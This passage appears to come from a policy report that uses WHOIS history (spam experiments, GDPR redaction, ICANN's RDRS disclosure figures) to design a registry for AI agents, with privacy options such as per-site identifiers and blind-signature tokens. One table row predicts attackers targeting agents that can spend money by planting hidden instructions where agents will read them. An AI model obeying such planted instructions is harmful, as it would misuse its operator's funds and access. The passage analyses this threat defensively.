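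WHOIS often failed in this kind of case. The owners of hacked websites had every reason to want a warning, but 62 percent of them were impossible to reach by telephone, and Clayton and Mansfield's callers got through to only about a quarter. An agent registry would have to do much better to be useful to the mill.

Other operators are honest but careless. If the bakery ignores the mill's call and its agent disrupts four more websites, a shared identifier would let the five owners compare complaints and show a court that the bakery knew about the fault. This might make operators more careful, but the WHOIS research didn't test whether registrants behaved better when people could identify them.

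### Agents with dishonest operators

Somebody planning to flood hotels with false bookings has no reason to register honestly. The Danish checks suggest that a large booking platform could still protect itself by admitting only agents whose operators have proved their identity. The Chinese case suggests that the false bookings might then move to the booking forms of small hotels that can't afford similar checks, leaving those hotels with more false bookings than before.

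A free registry that accepts automatic applications would suit a developer who starts hundreds of agents a day, but INFERMAL suggests that it would also attract fraudsters. ICANN's clarifications recommend that registrars offer API access only to customers they have vetted. An agent registry could do the same and limit new operators to a few agents, registered by hand.

Investigators could look for repeated details in an agent registry, but they might find fewer than in WHOIS. An AI model can invent a different name and address for every entry, and software can easily create a new cryptographic key for each agent. Payment cards and verified company numbers are harder to replace, so they would be better for linking entries. The registry could compare them without publishing them.

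Revoking an agent's identifier would also be a weaker remedy than suspending a domain. A suspended domain stops working for everyone, but an agent without a valid identifier can still use any website that doesn't ask for one.

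## How was public contact data misused, and whom would an agent registry expose?

Until 2018, anyone could read the contact details in most WHOIS records, and many of those details belonged to private individuals. NORC's *WHOIS Registrant Identification Study* (2013) sorted 1,600 randomly chosen generic domains by the names in their records. Companies and other legal entities appeared to hold 39 percent and individuals 33 percent. Another 20 percent used a privacy or proxy service, and the study couldn't classify the remaining 8 percent.

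ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2009) required registrars to publish each registrant's name and postal address, as well as a name, postal address, email address and telephone number for an administrative and a technical contact. Someone who ran a website alone from home would normally be the registrant and both contacts, so anyone could look up their home address and telephone number online for free.

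### An experiment with 400 invented people

People get spam for many reasons, so registrants who receive it can't easily tell whether WHOIS is to blame. In *Empirically Measuring WHOIS Misuse*, Leontiadis and Christin got around this by inventing registrants whose details appeared only in WHOIS.

In the summer of 2012, Leontiadis and Christin registered 400 domains through 16 registrars, divided equally between .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Some domain names were random strings, while others looked like a person's name, a pair of words or a business such as a hotel. Each invented registrant had a unique name and email address. To save money, the researchers had the registrants share 80 telephone numbers and three American post office boxes, written to look like street addresses. They then recorded everything that arrived at these addresses and numbers over six months.

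| Channel | Domains affected | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 70.5% | 7,221 spam messages |
| Telephone | 5% | 39 voicemails, 30 of them from one company selling website advertising |
| Post | 4 of the 400 | 4 letters, two of them offering to submit the domain to search engines |

The telephone figure is conservative because it includes only callers who offered web services or mentioned one of the domains or registrants. Another 38 percent of the 674 voicemails were recordings that asked the listener to press a key, and these callers might have dialled numbers at random.

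Spammers also guess email addresses, so Leontiadis and Christin collected mail sent to unpublished addresses at the same 400 domains. Only 15 percent of the domains received any. WHOIS therefore seems to explain most of the spam, assuming registrars didn't sell the addresses themselves. One registrar's 25 domains received 80 percent of the spam, and that registrar stated in its customer agreement that it might use WHOIS data for marketing. The other domains received an average of about four messages each in six months.

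This misuse was more a nuisance than a danger. Leontiadis and Christin scanned attachments during the first four months and found malware only in messages to the unpublished addresses.

#### Which domains got more spam?

Spam reached 94 percent of .biz domains but 60 percent of .com domains. Each extra dollar in a domain's price was associated with 15 percent lower odds of receiving spam. Domains that looked like a person's name also had slightly lower odds, but that might have been because they were the only ones with a hyphen.

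The usual protection against harvesting, the automatic collection of records, is a rate limit, which blocks anyone who sends too many queries. One registry allowed only four queries before a temporary block, while the registrars that set limits allowed 83 on average. Six of the 16 registrars had no protection against harvesting. Without any, the odds of receiving spam were 2.3 times as high. But registrars that limit queries may also protect their customers in other ways, so the limits may not account for the whole difference.

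Hiding the address reduces spam even more. *Decoding GDPR's Impact on WHOIS Data and Spam Emails* (Sattler, 2025) describes a year-long experiment with 66 domains. Those with public contact details received an average of 12.76 spam emails, and those with hidden details received 0.12.

The public domains in that experiment still got only about one spam message a month. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee likewise concluded in *Is the WHOIS Service a Source for email Addresses for Spammers?* (2007) that publishing an address in WHOIS virtually guaranteed some spam, but it didn't think WHOIS was the main source.

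### From single lookups to daily lists

WHOIS answers a query about one domain at a time. Verio, an American company that sold web hosting, wanted to reach everyone who had just registered a domain, because those people would soon need a website. The judge in the Southern District of New York's *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio Inc* (2000) described how its "Project Henhouse" worked:

1. Each day, Verio downloaded the full list of .com, .net and .org names.
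2. It compared this list with the previous day's to find the new names.
3. Its software looked up which registrar had sold each new name.
4. The software then queried that registrar's WHOIS service for the holder's contact details.
5. Verio gave the results to its telephone sales staff.

Verio contacted new registrants within days. Some customers of the registrar Register.com thought it was the one calling, because the callers said they were ringing about the domain registration. Register.com let customers choose whether to receive marketing, so those who hadn't agreed to it complained.

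Register.com sued Verio in August 2000 and won a preliminary injunction that December. Two Second Circuit judges upheld it in *Register.com, Inc. v. Verio, Inc.* (2004).

Verio reasonably argued that Register.com couldn't ban people from using WHOIS data for marketing by telephone and post, because its contract with ICANN obliged it to allow any lawful use except mass email. The judges accepted that the ban broke Register.com's promise to ICANN, but held that Verio couldn't enforce a promise made to somebody else and should have complained to ICANN.

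Verio also argued that it had never agreed to the ban, because the terms appeared only after each reply. The judges compared Verio to a visitor who takes an apple from a roadside stall and notices the price sign only on the way out. The visitor may owe nothing for the first apple, but can't keep taking free apples every day. The judges also accepted that Verio's software used a significant part of Register.com's computing capacity, and that the system might crash if other companies did the same.

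A third judge, Fred Parker, would have lifted most of the injunction, but he died before the court ruled. In his draft opinion, he pointed out that Register.com also sold web services and already had its customers' details from the registration form. The marketing ban therefore protected customers from unwanted calls, but it also protected Register.com from a competitor.

#### Copies for sale

ICANN changed its contract in 2001 to let registrars forbid mass marketing by telephone and fax. But the 2009 contract still required registrars to offer a complete copy of their records every week, for at most $10,000 a year. Buyers had to promise not to use the data for marketing, and they could resell it only as part of a product that didn't let anyone extract most of the records.

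Other sellers charged less. Domain Name Wire, a trade news site, reported that a Florida man sold daily lists of new registrations, with contact details, for $500 a quarter. The site's editor learned of the offer from a text message at 4:19 a.m. The seller denied that his lists led to spam and said he cut off clients who used them for untargeted marketing. He also said one client wanted the phone numbers checked against do-not-call lists, which suggests that the client planned to call them.

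Contact details can also stay public in copies after a registry hides them. In November 2017, New Zealand's Domain Name Commission began letting non-commercial holders of .nz domains hide their contact details, and more than 23,000 did so in nine months. But DomainTools, an American company that sells investigation tools, had already copied .nz records into its own database and continued to publish old ones. In *Domain Name Commission Limited v. DomainTools, LLC* (2018), a judge in the Western District of Washington granted a preliminary injunction against the company. While the lawsuit continued, DomainTools had to stop collecting .nz records and take down those it had published, according to Domain Name Wire, and an appeals court upheld the order. The Commission needed an American court to make its privacy option effective against one company, and there may have been other copies.

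### Harassment

In July 2015, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and dozens of other organisations wrote to ICANN about a more serious kind of misuse. Their letter, EFF (2015), describes how somebody used the WHOIS record of Randi Harper, an activist against online harassment, to "swat" her, which means they made a false report to send armed police to raid her home. Harper had warned the police that this might happen, and that was the only reason they didn't break down her door.

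This is good evidence that a WHOIS record can help an attacker, but it is a single case, and Harper herself signed the letter. In New Zealand, vulnerable people told the Domain Name Commission that they feared for their safety if it published their details, and one former registrant called it "far too dangerous" to have a .nz domain again. These fears are understandable, but neither they nor Harper's case show how often such attacks happened.

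Leontiadis and Christin also surveyed real registrants before their experiment. About 44 percent reported some misuse, mostly spam, and very few reported anything worse, such as identity theft. Only 57 people replied, so the survey could easily have missed a rare harm.

The letter opposed a proposal to stop commercial websites from using privacy services. The signatories argued that this would expose people who sell games they have made, run a shop from home or raise money for medical treatment. NORC had found that domains registered by individuals were about as likely as the rest to show signs of commercial activity, such as advertising, so the proposal could have affected many people. Domain Incite's *ICANN restarts work on controversial Whois privacy rules* reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions or sent comments against the proposal, and that ICANN didn't approve it.

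### Who benefited from open records?

The same openness helped people with good reasons to look. A shopper could compare the name on a website with the one in its record before paying, and a journalist could check who was behind an anonymous political site. M3AAWG lists police, antivirus companies and spam blocklist providers among those who relied on WHOIS. Trademark owners used it to find counterfeit sellers. After the DomainTools ruling, the law firm Finnegan warned that brand owners would have to spend more time and money identifying these sellers.

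EFF and its allies agreed that people have valid reasons to check on a business, but said they had found no evidence that privacy services made this difficult. They added that police and copyright holders could already get hidden details through legal channels.

It is hard to let investigators in and keep marketers out, because both want large numbers of records. An investigator who links fake shops by their shared mailboxes needs a searchable copy of the whole database, preferably with old entries. DomainTools sold such a copy, and the Domain Name Commission wanted the old entries removed from it.

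### What would an entry reveal about a hobbyist?

Suppose the potter Anna Berg, who shares her name with the fictitious owner of the fake online shop, runs a personal AI agent on her home computer. It orders her clay, answers messages about the few bowls she sells and handles various private errands. If an agent registry were as open as WHOIS once was, a stranger could learn the following from her entry:

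- her name and home address
- her telephone number and email address
- that she uses an AI agent, and since when
- which model and software the agent runs on
- what the agent may do, such as read her email or spend up to $200

The first two items were in WHOIS, and some proposals would add the others. The "agent card" that Chan and colleagues describe, for example, would list an agent's tools and permissions. These details would help a website decide whether to trust the agent, but a thief could also learn from them that the agent can spend money.

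Neither S. 5051 nor Estonia's bill would create such a public record. However, the US bill's June draft would require Anna to register as a provider if she used her own agent on a large platform.

### One identifier at every website

WHOIS exposed people who had published something. Visitors to berg-pottery.example could look up Anna's record to find out who owned the site. When Anna visited other websites, they received her IP address and perhaps a cookie that she could delete, but not her domain name.

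An agent identifier would go with Anna's agent wherever it went. If it showed the same one everywhere, three websites might have these records:

| Website | Identifier | What the website knows |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 7f3a9c | Orders arthritis medicine for Anna Berg, 3 Mill Lane |
| Recruitment site | 7f3a9c | Looks for office jobs near her home |
| Housing site | 7f3a9c | Looks for flats under $900 a month |

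The recruitment and housing sites never asked for a name. But a data broker who buys their records and the pharmacy's can match the identifier across all three and conclude that Anna Berg has arthritis, wants to give up pottery and can't afford much rent. A meaningless identifier doesn't prevent this, because the pharmacy needs her name to deliver the medicine. With an open registry, the broker could look up her name there instead of buying the pharmacy's records.

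Flanagan worries about this kind of matching and notes that agents can reveal more than browsing does. An airline can tell from its website that somebody is looking at flights. An agent might also disclose that its user has a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview they must keep from their employer. Not every company involved in the booking needs these details.

Tracking people through their agents' identifiers is still a prediction, but companies have tracked people across websites for years, so they would have the motive and the skills. Such tracking is also hard to avoid because it depends on the feature that makes identifiers useful, which is that different websites can recognize the same agent. Without that, they couldn't compare complaints about a careless operator.

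### Misuse aimed at agents and their operators

Registries of agents are too new to have much of a record of misuse. The table sets some predictions beside what happened with WHOIS.

| Misuse | Predicted for agents | Observed with WHOIS |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of targets | An attacker looks for agents that can spend money and run on outdated software, then hides instructions where they will read them | Salespeople used lists of new registrants; Leontiadis and Christin found no malware sent to published addresses |
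| Spying by rivals | Another baker notices that the bakery has registered an agent to take orders for wedding cakes | Verio used Register.com's records to find its new customers |
| Impersonation | A fraudster copies the bakery's details into an entry for a different agent | Some registrants reported that fraudsters had copied their details to register similar domains and pose as them |
| False complaints | A rival reports the bakery's agent for spam, hoping that the registry will suspend it | The studies above didn't measure this |

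Attackers would gain more from a list of agents than from a list of domains. A domain record doesn't describe the website's software, so an attacker has to examine the site to identify it. Attackers wouldn't need to do this for agents if a registry publicly listed each agent's software and permissions. The registry could instead give these details only to a website already dealing with the agent.

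Spying is a problem mainly if the registry lists individual agents. If it has one entry for the whole bakery, the other baker learns only that the bakery uses agents. The registry's operator would still see everything and might also sell agent software, which would give it the same advantage over its competitors that Register.com had over Verio.

Impersonation is hard to prevent without identity checks, because a signature doesn't verify the name in an entry. Publishing fewer details would at least give an impostor less to copy.

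To discourage false complaints, the registry could ask complainants for a copy of a request that the agent had signed. A rival who had never dealt with the bakery's agent wouldn't have one. Other rivals could still exaggerate what the agent did, so the registry should hear from the bakery before it suspends anything.

### Which remedies would work?

#### Listing only organisations

The simplest way to protect Anna is to leave individuals out and require only registered companies to appear. The rule should depend on legal form rather than on whether somebody earns money, because Anna sells bowls and would count as commercial under an earnings test.

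The hotel would then get no help if an individual's agent made the false bookings. Operators who wanted to avoid registration could also claim to be individuals. And if large websites admitted only registered agents, Anna's might no longer work there, so she would need another way to register.

#### A role address

The registry could publish an alias like agent-4821@registry.example instead of Anna's name and address, and forward complaints to her. Privacy services for domains already forward messages this way and often disclose the customer's details in response to a court order, according to CIO's *Proposal to limit anonymized domain registration ignites furor*.

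A role address would be enough for most accidents. The mill that received the same order 600 times wants the operator to stop the agent and doesn't need to know where she lives. To keep out spam, the registry could accept complaints only through a form that asks for the agent's identifier and the time of the incident. But a role address is no use for serving court papers, or if Anna doesn't read her messages.

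#### Rate limits

Rate limits are easy to impose, and Leontiadis and Christin's results suggest that they reduce spam. The hotel would hardly notice them, because it needs only one or two lookups. Determined harvesters can still get around them. Domain Name Wire suggests that spammers could pay people to collect WHOIS records by hand.

Rate limits are a good supplement to hiding home addresses, but they can't replace it, because a stalker needs to look up only one person.

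#### A different identifier for each website

Anna's agent could combine a secret number with each website's name to produce a different identifier for the pharmacy, the recruitment site and the housing site. Each site would recognise the agent when it came back and could block it, but the three could no longer match their records by identifier. If the agent misbehaved at the pharmacy, the pharmacy could report the agent's identifier to the registry, which would have a copy of the secret number and could work out that the agent was Anna's.

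Five websites with complaints about the same agent wouldn't know they were dealing with the same one, but the registry could notice and contact the operator. The protection is incomplete, because websites could still match Anna's name, payment card or IP address. The registry would also become an attractive target for hackers and governments, since it could link everything. Still, this seems the best compromise for most personal agents, because the hotel can get an operator stopped without learning her name.

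#### Proof without a name

A credential could prove that an agent's operator has registered without letting anyone, including the registry, identify her. One method is the *blind signature*, which is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature goes through to the paper inside, but the signer never sees what is on it.

Anna proves her identity to the registry. Her software then picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to the registry, which signs the disguised number. The software removes the disguise and is left with a signed token that the registry has never seen.

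In a version with small numbers, all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33. The registry signs a number by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 3.

1. Anna's software picks 4 as the token and 2 as the disguise. It multiplies 4 by 2³ and sends the result, 32.
2. The registry signs 32. The remainder of 32⁷ is again 32, so it sends that back.
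3. The software divides by the disguise, 2, and gets 16.
4. A website checks the signature by calculating 16³, which is 4,096. The remainder is 4, which matches the token.

The registry saw only 32, and the website saw only 4 and 16. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, with extra safeguards against forgery. If Anna uses a new token on each visit, the tokens don't help websites track her, even if the websites share their records with the registry.

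But if Anna's agent floods the hotel with false bookings, nobody can use the token to find her or revoke her registration. Some designs therefore add an encrypted copy of the user's name that only a court or another trusted party can decrypt. Users would have to trust that party not to unmask innocent people.

The hotel might not need to know anyone's name. It could require one token for each booking, and the registry could issue each person no more than 20 a day. A criminal could still buy tokens from other people, but an agent with only its own operator's tokens would have to stop after 20 bookings instead of 300.

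## What happened when WHOIS data was closed to the public?

Until May 2018, ICANN's contracts obliged registrars to publish every customer's name and contact details. That month, registrars stopped publishing these details for most customers because a European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was about to take effect. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal reason to use any information about an identifiable person, and publishing it counts as a use. The person's consent is one such reason, but silence doesn't count as consent.

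The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. ICANN issued its instructions to registrars, the Temporary Specification, only eight days before that. Registrars still had to collect the same details but could now leave most of them out of their replies to WHOIS queries.

In April 2018, a lookup of berg-pottery.example would have shown the name, street address, telephone number and email address of Anna Berg, the potter. In June, most of those fields would have read "redacted for privacy", and the lookup would have given a web form or stand-in address for reaching her by email. It would still have shown her state or province, her country, her organisation if she had entered one, the registrar, the name servers and the date she registered the domain.

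ICANN let registrars decide whether to hide every registrant's details or only those the GDPR protected. The GDPR doesn't protect data about companies as such, and it doesn't cover every registrant in the world.

### How much did registrars hide?

The largest study of the change is *From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, which Lu, Liu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021. A security company gave them 1.2 billion WHOIS records, collected in 2018 and 2019, for 267 million domains.

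Lu and colleagues identified hidden records by their similarity to one another, because there were too many records to read and a search for "redacted" would have missed phrases such as "statutory masking enabled". For each registrar or registry, their software grouped a week's records of European registrants by similar text in the contact fields. Records that fitted no group probably contained real details. Somebody who registers hundreds of domains also produces a group of similar records, so the software looked for personal names in each group and counted the group as unprotected if it found one.

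Of 143 large registrars and registries, 124 ended up hiding nearly all their European records, most of them only after ICANN published its instructions. At GoDaddy, the share of records that didn't fit into any group of similar records fell from 89 percent in early April 2018 to 0.2 percent in August. This suggests that GoDaddy had replaced the owners' details with standard text, which makes records look alike.

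The study also found that 80 of those 124 hid the details of registrants outside Europe. Lu and colleagues report this as more than 60 percent, but the share was 91 percent among the 88 that had enough non-European records for a comparison. A large registrar told the researchers that it was easier to treat all customers alike, especially with a week to prepare and more privacy laws on the way. A law written for European registrants changed WHOIS almost everywhere, although they held only about 12 percent of the domains in the data.

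Some registrars also made their customers hard to contact. Of 73 registrars that hid European records, 52 offered a web form or a forwarding address for each domain. Another 15 gave a general address or a link to a system for requesting data, and 6 gave no contact information.

#### The share of registrants anyone could identify

Lu and colleagues measured what registrars did, but not how many domains still had a named holder. Aaron, Chapin and colleagues (2021) measured this for the consulting firm Interisle in *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study*. They randomly sampled 3,000 generic domains in October 2020 and compared the domains' records with older copies.

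Before the change, 75.7 percent of domains had a record that named the registrant. By late 2020, only 13.5 percent did. Registrars or registries had redacted the records of 57.3 percent, and privacy or proxy services covered the other 29.2 percent. The 75.7 percent includes records with false names, so the loss of accurate names was smaller.

Aaron and colleagues estimate that only about 11.5 percent of domains belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protected, so registrars had hidden roughly five times as many records as the law required. That is probably an upper bound, because a company's record can contain an employee's name and direct telephone number, and a registrar with millions of customers can't easily tell which records do. The study's funders included DomainTools, Facebook and Microsoft, which all had reasons to want more open data, though Interisle says they did not influence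 the findings.

Contact data has since become even less available. A newer Interisle study, sponsored by the .com registry Verisign, found that nearly 90 percent of generic domains now lack identifying contact data and that proxy services run by registrars themselves have grown rapidly. Schnell summarises the study for Verisign in *New Data on Domain Name Contact Availability and Privacy*. GAC notes that many leading registrars now provide privacy or proxy services by default.

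A registrar that redacts Anna's record still has her name on file and could disclose it to someone who asks. But if a proxy service registered the domain for her, the service is the official registrant, and the registrar can truthfully answer that the registrant's details are already public.

### Did crime increase?

Two industry groups, M3AAWG and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, asked investigators how the change had affected them. Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson (2021), in *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS*, report the results:

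- 94 percent said redaction made it harder to investigate links between malicious domains and the people behind them.
- 83 percent said it took longer to deal with malicious domains.
- 71 percent said their investigations now took too long to contain a threat.
- 2 percent thought ICANN's rules were working.

Only 277 people answered the survey, a response rate of 7 to 11 percent given that the mailing lists invited had an estimated 2,500 to 4,000 members. People whose work had suffered had more reason to answer, and members of M3AAWG, which had long argued for access, wrote the questions. Still, the answers fit how investigators used WHOIS. They linked fake shops through shared mailboxes and telephone numbers, and those fields disappeared. Lu and colleagues found that 35 of 51 academic security papers that used domain WHOIS data relied on fields that registrars now hide.

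The survey is much weaker evidence that crime rose. About half of the respondents had seen more malicious domains, but 36 percent couldn't tell. Weissinger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of ICANN's rules from a general rise in online crime. Counting phishing sites before and after May 2018 would have the same problem, because discounts and bulk registration also attract phishers.

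The .us domain, where registrants' details must be public, offers a rough comparison. Lu and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the European .us records they examined were still unprotected, yet Interisle later counted 30,000 .us phishing domains in a year. Open records didn't keep phishers out of .us, though they may have helped investigators connect the domains afterwards.

The best-supported conclusion is that closing WHOIS made investigations slower and less complete. Whether it also led to more spam or phishing is unknown.

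### Asking for hidden data

Suppose somebody registers small-hotel-deals.example, copies a small hotel's photographs and takes deposits for rooms that don't exist. The registrar can suspend the site without telling anyone who registered it, but the hotel's owner needs the registrant's name to sue.

Since November 2023 she has been able to use the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS), a free ICANN portal that passes requests to registrars. GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025), from the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, explains how it works:

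1. The owner opens an account and accepts the terms. Nobody checks who she is.
2. She enters the domain name. The portal can continue only if the domain exists, has a generic ending and belongs to a registrar that has joined the service.
3. She chooses a category, such as consumer protection, and selects the data she wants. She explains why she needs it and on what legal basis, and attaches her evidence.
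4. The portal sends the request to the registrar at once. If the GDPR applies, the registrar usually has to weigh her reasons against the registrant's right to privacy.
5. The registrar discloses all or some of the data, refuses, or replies that the data is already public.

The portal has no message function, so a registrar with a question about the requester's evidence has to contact her some other way. She can mark the request "expedited", but the registrar isn't required to handle it faster.

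By June 2025, half of all approvals had come within two days and half of all refusals within four days. But the slowest tenth of approvals took 21 days or more, and the slowest tenth of refusals took at least 54 days.

#### Two years of results

By the time the pilot ended in November 2025, users had looked up more than 40,400 domain names and submitted over 3,700 requests, according to ICANN (2026). Registrars approved 26 percent of the requests and denied 55 percent. The remaining 19 percent were partial approvals or requests for data that was already public.

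That makes about 960 approvals, or roughly 2 for every 100 names looked up. Most of the other 98 were never refused, because more than nine in ten lookups didn't lead to a request.

GNSO breaks down the 32,690 lookups made up to June 2025. Of these, 41 percent were for names the service doesn't handle, such as those with country endings, or for text that wasn't a domain name. Another 10 percent were for domains that didn't exist, and 24 percent were for domains at registrars that hadn't joined. Only 8,056 lookups, about a quarter, reached a registrar that would accept a request.

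The success rate therefore depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point, to June 2025 | Number | Full approvals (837) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All names looked up | 32,690 | 2.6% |
| Names at a participating registrar | 8,056 | 10.4% |
| Requests submitted | 3,264 | 25.6% |
| Requests the registrar had closed | 3,038 | 27.6% |

Even the second row doesn't show that users gave up in frustration. Some were probably curious, and others may have sent their requests directly to the registrar, since users downloaded the form for a participating registrar 1,679 times. But GNSO reports that some people found the form too frustrating and abandoned their requests.

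Registrars could leave the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS) at any time. Participation peaked in February 2025 at 95 registrars, which managed 60 percent of generic domains. *Huge registrars flee from RDRS* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ten registrars belonging to two large groups left in June 2025. Users submitted 68 requests that month, the lowest number up to then. The pilot ended with 80 registrars, which managed 46 percent of generic domains.

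### Who was to blame for the refusals?

Registrars had to give at least one reason for each refusal and could give several. Across 1,865 denials up to June 2025, they chose these:

| Reason for denial | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The law doesn't allow disclosure | 651 |
| Information was missing, or the requester didn't answer a question | 639 |
| Other | 401 |
| The request needed some other correction | 287 |
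| The request broke the service's terms | 272 |
| The domain had moved to another registrar | 23 |
| The data was already public | 1 |

Registrars cited a legal bar to disclosure in at most 35 percent of the denials. The counts also include test requests from the first months, which registrars turned down.

Registrars say that many requests were poor. Some requesters chose the "law enforcement" category without working in law enforcement. Most "expedited" requests didn't meet the criteria, and registrars downgraded 140 of them. CircleID's *Meeting Report ICANN's Registration Data Request Service Requestor Experiences* (2024) notes that a registrar could be liable under data protection law if it releases someone's details improperly. It faces less risk if it refuses a trademark owner, who can still go to court.

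Requesters reply that they can't fix a request if nobody tells them what is wrong with it. The Business Constituency (BC, 2025), which represents companies within ICANN, wants registrars to give more specific reasons. It also complains that businesses often have no recourse when a privacy or proxy service holds the data. RDRS doesn't require registrars to look up the customer behind a proxy service, even when the service is their own.

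Some registrars didn't answer requests at all, at least in the early years. Weissinger and colleagues cite figures from AppDetex, a brand protection company that sent over 4,575 requests between September 2020 and February 2021. Only 10 percent of the requests produced a registrant's details, and 61 of the 182 registrars it contacted never responded.

#### Tucows's figures

Tucows, a large Canadian registrar, has run its own system for data requests since 2018. It reports that in the last four months of 2025 it received 116 requests, disclosed data in 60 percent of cases and denied 6 percent. Tucows credits these results to better requests, which it says are partly due to registrars' guidance on what to include.

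The two denial rates, 6 percent and 55 percent, aren't comparable. If a requester doesn't answer a follow-up question, Tucows records the request as abandoned, while in RDRS this is a ground for denial. Tucows also charges some requesters at least $3,000 a year, though it can waive the fee for non-commercial or one-off requests. The fee may discourage weak requests and perhaps some good ones.

Tucows left RDRS in early 2025. Murphy reports that the company objected to the system's poor user experience, its effect on privacy, and the way its statistics made registrars look more obstructive than they were. Tucows's own figures show that a registrar can approve most requests when it helps people write them, but they don't show how other registrars behave.

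### The rules now

ICANN's Registration Data Policy replaced the temporary rules on 21 August 2025. Registrars must publish instructions for requesting data, and they can't accept requests only from the police. A registrar that refuses a request must explain its decision clearly enough for the requester to understand, and if it weighed the requester's interests against the registrant's, it must say how.

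ICANN can enforce these steps but can't overrule the decision. ICANN's *Enforcement of Nonpublic Registration Data Disclosure Request Requirements* (2026) reports 29 investigations in the first eight months. Fifteen registrars or registries corrected the instructions on their websites, and three improved how they reviewed and answered requests. If a registrar fully explains its decision to the hotel's owner, ICANN will close her complaint even if she thinks the explanation is wrong.

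#### Urgent requests

A separate rule covers requests involving an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, or an imminent risk of serious injury or child exploitation. In 2023, ICANN planned to ask for an answer "generally within 24 hours", with extensions that could bring the total to three business days. Its security advisers objected that response times for threats to life are measured in minutes, and GAC objected too. ICANN published a 24-hour limit on 12 May 2026, nearly three years later.

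The limit wasn't yet in force in June because registrars had no reliable way to tell a police officer from an impostor. Since February 2025, a group that includes Interpol, Europol and the FBI has been working on a way to verify officers, and ICANN will set a starting date for the limit when that system is ready.

Such a check is needed because a stalker could claim to be a detective. People who send requests to Tucows also use the word "urgent" loosely. In late 2025, the company received four requests marked urgent, all about fraud, and none qualified. A fifth request did qualify, but the sender hadn't marked it as urgent.

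#### The permanent system

RDRS was a trial for a more ambitious plan, the System for Standardized Access/Disclosure (SSAD). The GNSO approved 18 recommendations for SSAD in 2020. The system would verify every requester's identity, require all registrars to take part and set deadlines for their answers. Requesters would pay most of the cost.

ICANN's board declined to adopt the recommendations in March 2026. A new team is due to propose changes by February 2027, and RDRS will stay open until December 2027. Tucows doesn't think SSAD is worth building. Identity verification was one of the main costs in ICANN's estimate, and some members of GNSO's committee pointed out that verification wouldn't remove the harder job of weighing each request.

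Even the simple portal was expensive for its level of use. ICANN had spent $2.87 million on it by June 2025, or about $880 per request. Most of this went to staff, and an extra request costs ICANN almost nothing, so a busier system would cost much less per request.

### Could a request keep up with an agent?

If the small hotel's owner traced false bookings to a meaningless DNSid name such as agent-7f3a9c2b.example, they would have to make the same kind of request as for the fake hotel site.

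Suppose the agent makes one false booking every ten seconds across many hotels. The table shows how many it could make before each response arrives if nothing else stops it.

| Response | Time | False bookings by then |
|---|---|---|
| Old copies of a revoked DNSid record expire, using the draft's example setting | 5 minutes | 30 |
| A phishing site goes offline after it appears on a public list (average) | 61 minutes | 366 |
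| A registrar answers an urgent police request, once the new limit applies | 24 hours | 8,640 |
| A registrar approves an ordinary RDRS request (median) | 2 days | 17,280 |
| The slowest tenth of RDRS approvals | 21 days or more | 181,440 or more |

The 24-hour limit wouldn't help the hotels, because false bookings don't threaten anyone's life. The hotels might also need several requests to find the tour company. A registrar might identify a proxy service, which might identify a software vendor such as Roomfinder, which might identify the tour company. Three requests at two days each would take most of a week, and any of the three companies could refuse.

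A disclosure system that involves careful decisions will always be slower than an agent. An agent registry should therefore handle requests to stop an agent separately from requests to identify its operator. A stop request needs evidence of harm but no personal data, so the registry could forward it to the operator within seconds and suspend the agent's identifier if nobody responds. Identifying the operator can take days without adding to the damage, as long as the operator's records still exist when the decision is made. The registry could order the operator or vendor to preserve those records as soon as a complaint arrives.

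#### Better requests

Many RDRS refusals were avoidable. An agent registry could use a form that blocks incomplete complaints, and software could check the agent's signature on the evidence before anyone reads the complaint. The form should also let the registry ask the complainant questions, which would deal with many of the cases that RDRS counts as incomplete.

Software could filter out complaints about agents that aren't in the registry and send the rest to the right place. Three-quarters of RDRS lookups failed at that stage. The software still couldn't decide whether the hotel's reasons outweigh Anna's privacy.

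### What could stay public?

Registrars had about a week to redesign WHOIS in 2018, so most of them hid companies' data along with individuals'. A new registry can decide whether to publish each field before it collects any data.

| Field | If the operator is a company | If the operator is an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Public | Withheld |
| Company number and registered office | Public | Doesn't apply |
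| Home address and personal telephone number | Never collected | Withheld |
| Country | Public | Public |
| A way to send complaints | Public | Public, through a forwarding service |
| Whether the identifier is valid, suspended or revoked | Public | Public |
| What the registry checked, and when | Public | Public |

The registry should ask at registration whether the operator is a company, and check the answer against a business register. ICANN's rules never required registrars to distinguish companies from other registrants, and that distinction is hard to add later to millions of old records. A company should also give a role address, such as agents@bakery.example, so that its entry doesn't contain an employee's name.

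The forwarding service has to forward replies as well as messages. When Lu and colleagues registered their own domains and tested registrars' contact forms, the messages arrived, but a registrant could reply only from their real email address. With forms like these, if Anna answered a complaint about her agent, she would give a stranger the address the registry had hidden.

#### Linking without naming

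Even with this table, investigators would lack the shared details that once connected one fake shop to another. Lu and colleagues suggest replacing hidden fields with a "fuzzy hash", a code that shows how similar two entries are without revealing them. Investigators could then see that two domains probably had the same owner. But a stalker who knew Anna's name and address could compute the code for them and search for a match.

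An agent registry could keep private which identifiers belong to the same operator until it confirms abuse. If it revoked an agent's identifier for fraud, it could give websites the operator's other identifiers, and the websites could block them all at once. Honest users' agents would stay unlinked. The registry would need to be sure that the identifiers shared an operator, because a mistaken match would shut out somebody's agents everywhere.

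The growth of proxy services suggests that a company that wants to stay hidden could pay another firm to register its agents. The public entry would then be accurate but useless to the hotel. As a precaution, the registry could allow this only if the firm accepts responsibility for what the agents do or agrees to identify its customer by a fixed deadline.

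## Who would run an agent registry, and who could enforce it?

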